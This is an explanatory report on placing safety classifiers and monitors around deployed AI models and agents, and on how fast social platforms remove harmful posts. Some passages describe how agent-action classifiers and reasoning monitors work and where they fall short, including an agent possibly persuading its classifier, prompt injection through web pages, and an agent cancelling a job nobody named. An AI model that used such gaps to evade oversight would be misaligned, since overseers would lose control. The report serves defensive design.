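# Where to place automated safety checks around a deployed AI model

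## The points between a request and a reader where a check can sit

An automated safety check is a test that software runs on content or on an AI system's proposed action. Depending on the result, the system can block it, change it, send it to a person for review, or just keep a record. AI companies put these checks around their public models because training alone does not make a model decline every harmful request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate checks on a model's inputs and outputs as standard for the most advanced systems. Social media platforms have long run similar checks on what their users post.

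Many of these checks are classifiers. A classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the one it checks, that scores content for a particular kind of harm, such as help with building a weapon. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags whatever scores above it.

AI-written content can pass through three stages on its way to a reader. The generation stage runs from the user's request until the model delivers its answer or carries out an action. The distribution stage runs from when someone posts, sends or uploads the content until it stops spreading. The consumption stage is when the content appears on a recipient's screen. Each stage has at least one place for a check, and different organisations control different stages.

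A user might ask a chatbot for a notice, in the style of a city water company, telling residents not to drink the tap water. The user may work for the water company, be preparing an emergency drill, be writing a television script, or plan to post the notice as a hoax to frighten the whole city. The request could be worded identically in all of these cases.

### While the model is answering

The first place for a check is the prompt. Both the model's developer and a company that has built an application on the model can check it. Google advises application developers to filter inputs and outputs against policies they define themselves. A check on the prompt can block a request before the model produces any of its answer, but it also has the least information to use, only the words of the request and whatever earlier conversation the operator passes along. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends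 passing that history along because a user can spread a harmful purpose over several messages. Uploaded files are easier to judge when they match known material. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes comparing digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

The next place for a check is inside the model. As a model reads a prompt and writes an answer, it computes large sets of numbers, called internal activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A small classifier can read these activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers, which they call probes, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, also reads activations.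 It classifies the prompt before the answer begins, then scores the answer token by token. Only whoever runs the model can add a check here. For most commercial models, that is the developer or a cloud partner. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it is whoever hosts the copy, and they may prefer to have no checks. Activations can carry information about a request's meaning that its wording obscures, but they cannot show whether the person asking for the water notice works for the water company.

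The next place for a check is the answer itself. Chatbots normally stream the answer, showing each piece as the model produces it. A check can run during streaming and cut the answer off, but it cannot take back what the user has already read. To avoid this, an operator can withhold the answer until the check has finished, which makes the user wait. OpenAI does this for pictures in ChatGPT Images 2.0, where one check covers the text and images that go into the generator and another covers the finished picture before the user sees it.

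A check that reads only the answer can miss harmful content, because a paragraph that looks innocent by itself may be a harmful reply to a particular question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which assesses the prompt first and then reads each new stretch of the answer together with the conversation before it.

Suppose the user has given the job to an agent, a model that can use tools, and the agent proposes to log in to five accounts and post the notice from each. A check at this point can judge a specific action and prevent it, provided the check finishes before the action runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without being checked, but a classifier judges riskier steps, such as shell commands and calls to outside services,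 before they run.

That classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. But without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

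Several parties share control over this check. Anthropic writes the fixed rules, and the organisation using the agent lists the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team plans but gave enterprise administrators time to decide for their own organisations, according to its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

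### After the answer has been delivered

Once the user has the notice, the developer can still examine the stored conversation. This check cannot recall the text, but it can prevent the next attempt. It can also show patterns that no single exchange contains, such as one person requesting the same notice for forty cities from three accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account, which helps it find influence operations whose separate requests look harmless.

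Checking for misuse across conversations requires somebody to keep the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction and discarding it at once is not enough, since sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts. With its model Claude Fable 5, the company therefore began to retain conversations for 30 days. Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses found that hard to accept, so Anthropic worked with them to design an arrangement in which the customer can store the logs in its own cloud storage and review the flags, while Anthropic runs the detection.

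Once the user copies the notice into a social network, the developer has little control over it and the platform takes over. The platform normally can't see the prompt and may not know that a model wrote the text, but it can see the account, its age and its past posts, and it may find that a dozen other accounts uploaded the same notice within the hour. A check at upload can stop a post before anyone reads it. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company's systems remove millions of posts and accounts, mostly automatically and often before anyone sees them. Upload is also the first point on this route where anyone can catch content from a model that had no checks of its own.

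If the post goes up, the platform's ranking system determines how prominently it appears and to whom. The European Union's Digital Services Act, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, uses the term "recommender system" for any automated system that suggests information to users or sets its order or prominence. As people reshare the notice, report it, or reply that the water company's website mentions no problem, the platform gains evidence it did not have at upload. A check on ranking or resharing can limit how many more people see the post, but it can't protect those who have already seen it.

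The last point is the recipient's phone or computer. A check there may be controlled by the maker of the app, browser or operating system, by a parent or employer who manages the device, or by the recipient. Software on the device can hide a post, blur a picture or put a warning over it. It can check messages that the platform can't read because of end-to-end encryption, and it may have information about the reader, such as whether the account belongs to a child. But it protects only people whose devices have the software.

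### The placement decision

An early check acts before anyone is exposed to the content but has little evidence about how it will be used, while a later check has more evidence but acts after some harm is done. For example, a developer that blocks prompts asking for a notice that tap water is unsafe also blocks the water company from drafting a real one. A platform that waits until a fake notice has spread may be nearly certain that it is a hoax, but by then residents are already buying up bottled water.

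The rule is rough. A developer who reviews stored conversations learns a good deal about the user but almost nothing about where the text went. A check on the recipient's device comes last but still acts before that particular recipient sees the text.

For each kind of harm, the people responsible have to choose where to check and whether the content waits for the result. A blocking check must finish before the content or action goes ahead, so it can prevent the first instance of a harm, but every harmless request has to pass through it too. Later review runs on stored conversations after the answer has been delivered. It delays nobody and can use slower analysis, but it can't prevent the first instance.

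A check can also run while the model is working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions during a task. The monitor can pause or end the task, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it does. What the monitor can do also varies by product. For requests through OpenAI's API that carry no lasting conversation identifier, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

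### What can follow a flag

A flag records that a score passed a threshold, and the operator chooses what happens next. The simplest response is to refuse and show the user a short message instead of an answer. Operators also have milder options. For example, when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the prompt that steer the model toward a safer answer.

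Another option is fallback, which hands the flagged request to a less capable model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how Fable 5 falls back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifier blocks the request before any text appears, the user receives the second model's answer. If it blocks partway through, the second model continues from where the first stopped, and the text already on the screen stays there. Developers who build on Fable 5 have to switch fallback on in every request, or their users get a refusal when the classifier blocks.

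An operator can hold content it is unsure about. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI pauses the stream when the activations look suspicious, runs a second check, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. When an agent's task is held, people working in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review the action, whereas a task running through the API stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company expects these checks to interrupt some legitimate work.

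Platforms have different tools because the content already exists and belongs to somebody else. Meta sums up its own as "remove, reduce and inform". Removing takes the post down, reducing shows it to fewer people, and informing usually adds a label or warning to it. The Digital Services Act's definition of content moderation, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, also includes demonetisation, which stops the post from earning its author money.

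Developers and platforms can also act against the account. OpenAI may watch an account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it, restrict its access to biological or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban it. The company concedes that this is a coarse tool, since attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for a ban than for a pause, because a mistaken ban can make users lose their work, while a mistaken pause delays them by seconds.

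### Counting a check's mistakes

Every response in this list will sometimes affect someone who did nothing harmful. A false positive occurs when a check flags harmless content or conduct, and a false negative when it misses harmful content or conduct. The table shows both for a hypothetical check on 1,000 items, 20 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
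| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before any check runs, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the check catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

Companies often report a false-positive rate instead of precision, and the two are easy to confuse. For its coding agent, Anthropic defines the false-positive rate as the fraction of harmless actions that the classifier blocks. By that definition, the rate in the table is 49 of 980, or 5%. Yet nearly three of every four flags are wrong, because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. At that ratio, a 5% error rate on harmless items produces more false flags than there are harmful items.

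If 200 of the 1,000 items were harmful, a check with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch 180 of them and wrongly flag 40 harmless ones, so its precision would rise to about 82%. This matters for placement because the base rate of harmful items differs from point to point. A check on every prompt runs mostly on ordinary requests, while posts that readers have already reported usually include a much higher share of harmful ones.

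The operator can also change the threshold. Suppose a higher setting cuts the false positives in the table from 49 to 10 and the harmful items caught from 18 to 14. Precision rises to 58% and recall falls to 70%. Google tells developers to find the balance that suits their application, because filtering too much can also do harm. But changing the threshold gives the classifier no new information. If the water company and the hoaxer send the same prompt with the same history, they get the same score, so no threshold can flag one without flagging the other.

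## How many people see harmful content before it is taken down

Suppose the hoax water notice would have reached 10,000 residents if left up, but the platform removes it after 8,000 have read it. The removal prevents a fifth of the exposure, however fast the platform's staff worked once they knew about the notice. To calculate that share, a researcher needs to know how many people the post had reached when it was removed and how many it would have reached otherwise. The second number is hard to determine because it can't be observed once the post is removed.

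### What removals prevented on Facebook

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, estimated how many people saw harmful content before it was taken down, using just over 2 million public Facebook posts. US news sources had published the posts between 14 December 2020 and 15 January 2021, a period that includes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The data came from an earlier study of 2,551 news sources, whose researchers had checked the posts daily through CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts. Goldstein and colleagues counted 10,811 posts as removed because they had disappeared from these daily checks and were still missing in September 2021.

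CrowdTangle did not show how many people had seen a post, so the researchers counted engagement instead: likes and other reactions, shares, and top-level comments. Engagement is a rough substitute for exposure, since many people read a post without responding.

To estimate how much more engagement a removed post would have received, the researchers averaged how engagement grew with age for posts from the same page that had stayed up. They counted the growth on that average curve after the removed post's last appearance as the engagement that removal had prevented. They used a separate curve for viral posts, which they defined as those with at least 14,600 engagements. To test the method, they took 10,000 posts that had never come down, treated each as if it had disappeared at a typical moment, and compared the predicted engagement with the actual engagement. The predicted total was off by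 3.2% for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones.

On Facebook, 90% of all engagement with posts came within 30 hours of publication. In the three weeks before 4 January, which the researchers treated as a normal period, 3,843 posts disappeared, half of them within about 21 hours of publication. Most of their audience had already seen them by then, so the removals prevented only 21.2% of the engagement that the researchers predicted for these posts.

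Only 61 of the 3,843 posts were viral, but they drew 45% of all engagement with posts that later disappeared. They also stayed up longer, for a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the median removal time, the average viral post gained 1,583 engagements and the average ordinary post gained 7.5. Removing a viral post an hour earlier would therefore have prevented about 200 times as much engagement as removing an ordinary post an hour earlier. *Too little, too late* (2023), Cybersecurity for Democracy's plain-language summary of the study, recommends that people review posts that show signs of going viral.

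The attack on the Capitol did not change the pattern much at first. Removals between 4 and 11 January prevented 25.8% of predicted engagement. On 11 January Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of the campaign against the election result, and much older posts began to disappear the next day. Removals from 12 January onwards prevented 14.9% of predicted engagement. Nearly half of those posts had been up for more than 30 hours, and removing them prevented only 0.60% of their predicted engagement. Facebook was apparently applying a new rule to old posts. A faster classifier would not have helped with these, because the rule did not exist when people were reading them.

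### A second measurement, and what both miss

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) gave the name "prevented dissemination" to the share of a post's predicted engagement that its removal stopped. If a model predicts 1,000 engagements for a post and the platform removes it after 700, prevented dissemination is 30%.

Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) describes a study of over 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in American English, Ukrainian and Russian between June and August 2023. The researchers checked the English pages every six hours and the others every two hours to catch many short-lived posts that a daily check would miss. The median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement. The most popular 1% of posts drew 58% of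 all engagement in English, 57% in Russian and 45% in Ukrainian.

Only about 16,000 posts were removed, between 0.2% and 0.7% of the total depending on the language. Edelson and colleagues estimated that removal prevented 24–30% of these posts' predicted engagement. This is close to the 2021 figure of 21%, which is reassuring because the newer study covered more pages and languages and checked them more often. But the two teams share several members, and both studied public Facebook pages, so their results do not show how other platforms or private groups perform.

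Laura Edelson, who worked on both studies, blames a difference in speed: "Facebook has a fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation." If she is right, a platform could raise prevented dissemination by either detecting harmful posts sooner or spreading new posts more slowly.

Neither team knew why any particular post disappeared, and page owners sometimes delete their own. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children told Goldstein and colleagues that it routinely takes down notices about missing children once they are found. It accounted for 185 of the posts that disappeared, and those had stayed up for 7.3 days on average, against 2.7 days for all posts that disappeared. The researchers concluded from this and other patterns that Facebook had removed most of the rest. Edelson describes most of the removed posts in the 2023 data as "a variety of spam". The 24–30% figure therefore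 mainly measures how Facebook handles spam from news and entertainment pages, and it could be quite different for threats or weapon instructions.

The 2021 study also checked posts only once a day, which introduced errors in both directions. A post could stay up for as long as 24 hours after the last check that found it, so the true share of prevented engagement was probably lower than 21%. But the study often missed posts that went up and came down between checks, and removal worked best in those cases.

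A much larger gap in the data is the posts that Facebook blocked before publication, which CrowdTangle did not record. Goldstein and colleagues note Facebook's claim that it deletes up to 90% of violating content before anyone is likely to have seen it. Suppose that 100 harmful posts would each have drawn 1,000 engagements. A check at upload blocks 90 of them, and the platform removes the other ten late enough to prevent only 21% of their engagement. The platform has prevented 92,100 of 100,000 engagements, or about 92%, but an outside researcher who can see only the ten published posts would measure 21%. The researcher would still measure 21% if the upload check had blocked only half of the posts.

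The Facebook studies are evidence only about what removal achieves once an earlier check has let a post through, not about moderation as a whole. They also do not count harmful posts that nobody removed.

### Takedown delays on five platforms

Facebook may not be typical, and spam is not the most serious kind of content. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers content that platforms had classed as illegal, such as copyright violations, hate speech and child sexual abuse material. It uses the European Union's public database, set up under the Digital Services Act, in which platforms record each moderation decision. Each record includes when the content was published and when the platform acted, so the researchers could calculate the takedown delay.

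The analysis covers records from 2024 in which the platform gave illegality as its reason. It excludes LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had too few such records, and X, whose entries showed suspicious patterns.

| Platform | Records used | Estimated mean takedown delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
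| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The researchers estimated the mean delays by fitting a curve to each platform's records. They assumed that a platform removes the same fraction of the remaining illegal posts every day. With a mean delay of 31 days, half of the posts are gone after about 21 days, and 37% are still up on day 31. The records contain more very long delays than the fitted curves predict, so the researchers call their estimates optimistic.

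A platform's mean delay also depends on what kind of content it reports. Copyright violations make up 92% of the YouTube records, with a mean delay of 276 days, so the platform's overall mean mostly reflects copyright. On average, YouTube took down hate speech after 12 days, content that endangered children after 88 days, and privacy violations after 2,362 days, or about six and a half years. On TikTok, the means ranged from one day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud. The table therefore doesn't show that YouTube is 48 times slower than TikTok at removing the same material.

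A more basic weakness of the database is that the delays describe only a very small part of moderation. In over 99% of records, the platform gives a breach of its own terms as the reason, because the law does not require it to decide whether the content was also illegal. If TikTok removes a death threat within a minute under its own terms, that decision is not in the table. The part that the table does cover may well be slower than the rest, since a legal assessment takes longer than a check against the platform's terms. The platforms also report the records themselves, and each classifies content in its own way.

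### What a shorter delay would achieve

The database does not show how many people saw each post, so Truong and colleagues built a simulation to estimate it. The simulation is a social network of 10,006 accounts, joined by about 1.8 million follower links taken from real Twitter data. At every step, an account can post a new message, reshare one from its feed or do nothing. Some accounts are far more active than others, and the researchers estimated this variation from 81.6 million real posts. Accounts are more likely to reshare messages that are recent, popular and appealing. Whatever an account posts or reshares appears in its followers' feeds, and they can reshare it too.

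About 1% of new messages are illegal, and a tenth of the accounts produce most of them. At each step, every illegal message has the same chance of removal, 1 − e^(−1/τ), where τ is the mean takedown delay in days. This chance is about 15% for a mean delay of six days and about 63% for a mean delay of one day. A removed message disappears from every feed at once.

The researchers ran the simulation until the share of illegal messages in people's feeds stabilized. They then recorded that share (prevalence), the number of times users saw illegal messages (impressions), and the number of different users who saw at least one (reach). For each delay, they averaged 70 runs and compared them with 70 runs with no removals.

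With a mean delay below nine hours, removal cut prevalence, reach and impressions by about 95–100%. With a mean of one day, it cut reach and impressions by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it made no useful difference. The mean delays for TikTok and Facebook fall between nine hours and 46 days, where removal has some effect on prevalence. Those for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are longer than 46 days. The results barely changed with the amount of illegal content, the number of accounts posting it, or the shape of the network.

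In this simulation, cutting the mean removal delay from two days to nine hours would prevent a great deal of exposure to harmful content, while cutting it from 90 days to 60 would prevent almost none. This general pattern is probably right, but the exact thresholds are less certain. The removal formula and the activity rates are both measured in days, so one step of the simulation represents about a day. The simulation therefore cannot track a post's first few hours, when the median Facebook post in the 2023 study received half of its engagement.

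On Facebook, removal after a median of 21 hours prevented about a fifth of engagement, whereas in the simulation a mean delay of one day prevents about three-fifths of impressions. Part of the difference may come from posts that disappeared too quickly for the Facebook researchers to record. But the simulation also spreads messages only from accounts to their followers, without recommending posts from accounts a user does not follow. It therefore probably overstates how much exposure removal after a day prevents on a platform that pushes new posts to a large audience within hours.

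Truong and colleagues also had to assume that illegal messages are as appealing as legal ones. They point out that this is unlikely to be true of every type, since people rarely reshare child sexual abuse material but readily share pirated films. If illegal content is more engaging than average, the simulation understates the harm from slow removal. The simulation also treats all illegal content as equally easy to detect, which matters when considering how a platform could act sooner.

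### Most of the delay seems to come before detection

A takedown delay has two parts. First, the content is online but the platform doesn't know anything is wrong. The second part begins when a classifier flags the content or someone reports it, and lasts until the platform decides what to do. The EU database records only the start and end of the whole delay, so it doesn't directly show how long each part took.

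Platforms report that they usually act within a day of receiving a notice. Truong and colleagues cite transparency reports for 2024 in which most platforms gave a median of under 24 hours between a notice and the resulting action. In reports for Germany and Austria in 2022, platforms said they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours of a notice. On the fitted curve for Facebook, however, half of the illegal posts are still online after about three weeks. If the decision usually takes less than a day, most of those three weeks must have passed before anyone notified the platform.

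Snapchat shows an even wider gap. Snap's *India* (2026), a report on enforcement in February 2026, gives a median time from detection to final action of 0.8 minutes for sexual content, 1.1 minutes for child sexual exploitation and 4.9 minutes for self-harm and suicide. In the EU records, the mean delay from publication was 136 days. The figures can't be subtracted from each other because they come from different countries and years, and the Indian ones cover breaches of Snap's own rules. Still, a company can consistently report a response time of one minute and a takedown delay of months, because the first is measured from detection and the second from publication.

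Suppose the hoax notice is online for 20 days before anyone reports it, and then waits one day for a decision. Hiring enough reviewers to halve the wait would save half a day out of 21. A classifier that recognised the notice at upload would save all 21 days, and one that stopped the AI model from writing it would act before there was anything to take down. A legal deadline that starts when the platform receives a report, like extra reviewers, can only shorten the wait after the report.

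However, late detection does not prove that earlier detection was possible. Some illegal content goes unnoticed because a classifier misses something that was visible from the start, and a better classifier or an earlier check can help with that. In other cases, the platform lacks the information it needs until someone complains. It may have no way to tell that an uploader had no licence for a song, or that a person in a video never agreed to appear in it. This could explain the very long delays for copyright and privacy on YouTube, though the records do not include the reasons. Checking at upload would do little in such cases, because the platform would still lack that information.

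### What the platforms measure themselves

The studies above all start from content that was eventually removed. Platforms have access to everything their users see, so they can also measure harmful content that nobody has detected yet. Meta's measure, called prevalence, estimates the share of all views that went to content that breaks its rules. Facebook (2019) describes taking a sample of the content people see and having reviewers label how much of it breaks the rules. The sample is drawn from views, so a post's chance of being included rises in proportion to its views. Truong and colleagues use the same word for the share of illegal messages in people's feeds, whether or not anyone looks at them.

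Facebook lists four reasons why people see harmful content. The platform may detect it only after people have seen it, take too long to review it, review it and wrongly leave it up, or never find out about it. Measuring takedown delays captures only the first two, while measuring prevalence captures all four. Facebook says that in some cases, content it never finds out about contributes more than slow removal does.

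In the second quarter of 2026, the latest covered by Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier, and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, up from 0.09–0.10%. Meta attributes both increases to world events. At 0.2%, someone who views 500 posts a day would see one such post a day on average. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views, which Meta credits to large language models that caught content its earlier checks had missed. If that is right, better detection cut exposure to this content by more than a quarter in half a year.

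Prevalence measures what remains after all of the platform's checks have run, so it is not the base rate and cannot show how much those checks prevented. A platform could have a prevalence of 0.2% because it blocked many violent videos or because hardly anyone tried to post one.

Measured prevalence can also change when nothing has changed for users. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to improved reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample. Meta also said it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence, so comparisons across that change need some care.

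YouTube publishes a similar number, the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, this is the estimated percentage of video views, excluding spam, that go to videos that break YouTube's rules. Reviewers again judge a sample of views. When YouTube (2021) first published the rate in April of that year, it was 0.16–0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000, down more than 70% since 2017. The rate also depends on what the rules forbid. A stricter policy on online gambling in early 2025 caused a slight increase, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

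Facebook used to argue that the public should pay more attention to numbers like these than to speed, and its *Hard Questions* (2018) said that removal time was not the best metric for the company's work. The Facebook studies partly support this, since an hour's delay matters far more for a viral post than for one nobody reads. But a platform cannot tell from prevalence alone whether to speed up its reviewers or improve its classifiers. Goldstein and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish how long removed content stayed up, how many people saw it and how much of its potential audience never saw it.

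YouTube publishes some of this data by grouping removed videos according to how many views they had. In the last quarter of 2019, it removed 65% of them before anyone had watched. That percentage counts every video equally, but a few widely watched videos can have more views than all the rest combined. YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, covers several types of deceptive behaviour. For the type with the most removals, YouTube removed 7,316 videos in the EU, 630 of them before the first view and 612 after they had passed 10,000 views. Those 612 videos had at least 6.1 million views between them, more than twice as many as the 5,234 videos with 1,000 views or fewer could have had in total.

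## Working out how soon a check must act

The Facebook studies measured what removals achieved at Facebook's actual speed. Someone setting a deadline for a safety check also needs to know what removal after an hour or a minute would have achieved. A mathematical model of how posts spread can estimate this, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's assumptions.

### A model in which each post triggers more posts

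Schneider and Rizoiu's *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023) treats a harmful post as the start of a chain. People reply to it or reshare it, some of those responses are harmful too, and each of them draws further responses. Mathematicians call this a self-exciting process, which resembles the spread of an infection.

Potential harm, written n∗, is the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly triggers. It corresponds to the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people one patient infects. The half-life is the time a post takes to draw half of all its direct responses. The reaction time, written Δ, is the delay between publication and removal.

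If nobody removes anything, one post triggers n∗ others on average, those trigger n∗² more, and so on. In the model n∗ is below 1, so each generation is on average smaller than the last and the chain dies out. The expected total, including the first post, is 1 + n∗ + n∗² + n∗³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − n∗).

Removing a post stops it from drawing new responses. By then it has already triggered some, and the symbol n∗Δ stands for their average number. The model assumes that the platform removes each of these posts too, after the same delay. Every post in the chain therefore triggers n∗Δ others instead of n∗, and the expected total falls to 1/(1 − n∗Δ). The share of posts avoided is:

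harm reduction = (n∗ − n∗Δ) / (1 − n∗Δ)

The value of n∗Δ depends on how quickly responses arrive. In the model, the rate of direct responses to a post of age t is proportional to 1/(t + c)^(1 + θ), so it is highest at the start and then falls ever more slowly. The shift parameter c represents the short wait before people respond, which Schneider and Rizoiu set at 30 seconds. The exponent θ controls how fast people lose interest. Removing a post at age Δ prevents a fraction (c/(c + Δ))^θ of its direct responses. Setting this fraction to one half gives a half-life of c × (2^(1/θ) − 1), so c and the half-life determine θ.

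### Removal after a day, an hour and a minute

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. One set contained 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam, which is associated with climate change denial. The median estimates were n∗ = 0.75 and a half-life of 7.48 minutes. One such post therefore leads to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including itself.

With a half-life of 7.48 minutes and a c of half a minute, θ is almost exactly 0.25. The fraction of direct responses that removal prevents is therefore about the fourth root of c/(c + Δ). For removal after 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, that fraction is the fourth root of 0.5/1,440.5, or 13.6%. The other 86.4% have already arrived, so n∗Δ is 0.75 × 0.864 = 0.648, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.648), or about 2.8 posts. The table applies the same formula to shorter delays.

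| When the platform removes each harmful post | Direct responses per post | Expected posts in all | Harm reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0% |
| After 24 hours | 0.65 | 2.8 | 29% |
| After 1 hour | 0.52 | 2.1 | 47% |
| After 1 minute | 0.18 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Before publication | none | 0 | 100% |

Cutting the delay from 24 hours to one hour avoids 0.7 posts per chain, and cutting it from an hour to a minute avoids another 0.9. Blocking the first post avoids the remaining 1.2. Removal after publication can reduce harm by at most 75% here, because the first post always counts as one of the four.

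However, the model counts posts, so one that was up for a minute counts as much as one that was up for a day, which makes very fast removal look worse than it is. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) found in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* that views of a tweet peak on average 72 seconds after posting, so removal within a minute would come before most people had seen it.

Schneider and Rizoiu chose 24 hours because they understood the EU's Digital Services Act to require removal within that time. Truong and colleagues point out that the Act sets no fixed deadline and only requires platforms to act "expeditiously". Earlier German and Austrian laws did set a 24-hour limit for obviously illegal content.

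### Why late removal helps most with viral content

The other set contained 278,899 posts with #americafirst or a close variant, often about immigration and foreign policy. Its median potential harm was lower (0.44) and its half-life was longer (13.97 minutes). Without removals, one post leads to about 1.8 posts in total, including the original. Removal after 24 hours prevents 13% of these, less than half the figure for #climatescam.

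This happens, even though slower content should leave more time to act, because each response prevented on more viral content also prevents more later posts. Removal after 24 hours prevents 19% of the direct responses to each #americafirst post, compared with 14% for #climatescam. But each prevented #americafirst response would have started a chain of only 1.8 posts on average, compared with four for #climatescam. In a summary republished by Inforrm, a blog on media law, Rizoiu and Schneider describe this effect as breaking the word-of-mouth cycle.

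By the same reasoning, the deadline differs between hashtags. To avoid 20% of the harmful posts, a platform would have to remove #americafirst posts within 2.22 hours. It could wait more than 24 hours to remove #climatescam posts, and the formula gives a deadline of about a week.

Viral posts still need quick removal. Late removal prevents the most posts when content is viral, but the delay also lets the most through. Suppose a post has an n∗ of 0.9 and the same half-life as #climatescam. It leads to ten posts if nobody acts and to 4.5 if the platform removes each after 24 hours, a reduction of 55%. That is still more than a #climatescam post produces with no removal. Removing each post after a minute would reduce the total to 1.3.

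Schneider and Rizoiu suggest that reviewers concentrate on content with an n∗ above 0.8, where they think removal can prevent more than half of the harm. They would estimate n∗ for a new post by extrapolating from earlier discussions. That could work for a familiar conspiracy theory, but not for a new hoax, such as one about tonight's tap water, because there are no earlier discussions of it.

### Where the assumptions are weak

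Schneider and Rizoiu collected tweets by hashtag without judging which were harmful, and assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way. Even within one topic, #climatescam, they estimate that removal after 24 hours avoids anywhere from 15% to 50% of harmful posts, depending on the period. If harmful posts are more viral than the rest, the model underestimates both the percentage that removal avoids and the number of posts that remain. Testing this would require separate measurements for each kind of post. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) makes similar separate measurements for left- and right-leaning YouTube videos on controversial topics, with separate half-lives for views and for tweets about the videos.

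The result depends even more on the assumption that the platform removes every harmful response after the same delay. If it removes only the first #climatescam post after 24 hours and leaves the responses up, it prevents 10% of the posts instead of 29%. A platform that removes a hoax but misses the screenshots and rewritten copies is closer to the 10% case.

Real delays also vary enormously. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured how long the social network Bluesky took to put warning labels on posts. The median self-harm label arrived after about ten seconds, and three-quarters arrived within 19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took more than ten days. Suppose a platform removed 95% of #climatescam posts after ten seconds and the other 5%, chosen at random, after ten days. Its mean delay would be about 12 hours, and a post would lead to about 1.1 posts in all. If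 it instead removed every post after 12 hours, the total would be 2.7 posts. A platform's mean delay is therefore a poor guide to how many posts it prevents. In practice the slow 5% would not be random, and if they were the most viral posts, the first total would be higher than 1.1.

Schneider and Rizoiu quote average half-lives for whole platforms, from 24 minutes for Twitter to 3.75 months for Pinterest, taken from a self-published series. The latest edition, *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026), gives 52 minutes for X, formerly Twitter, 86 minutes for Facebook, 18.27 hours for Instagram and 10.6 days for YouTube. Some of the data are proprietary, which makes the figures hard to check. The series lists TikTok and Snapchat at zero minutes, with exceptions, so those two figures can't be used to set a deadline.

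In an independent study in January 2023, Pfeffer and colleagues repeatedly counted the views of about 5,000 tweets over eleven hours, then again after 24 hours. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to reach half of its 24-hour views, more than three times the 24 minutes that Schneider and Rizoiu quote from Graffius. Pfeffer and colleagues counted views while Graffius counts engagement, which may partly explain the difference. But Graffius's figure for Facebook, 86 minutes, is also about half of the three hours that Edelson and colleagues measured for engagement on news and entertainment pages. Anyone using these platform averages to set a deadline should allow for them to be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

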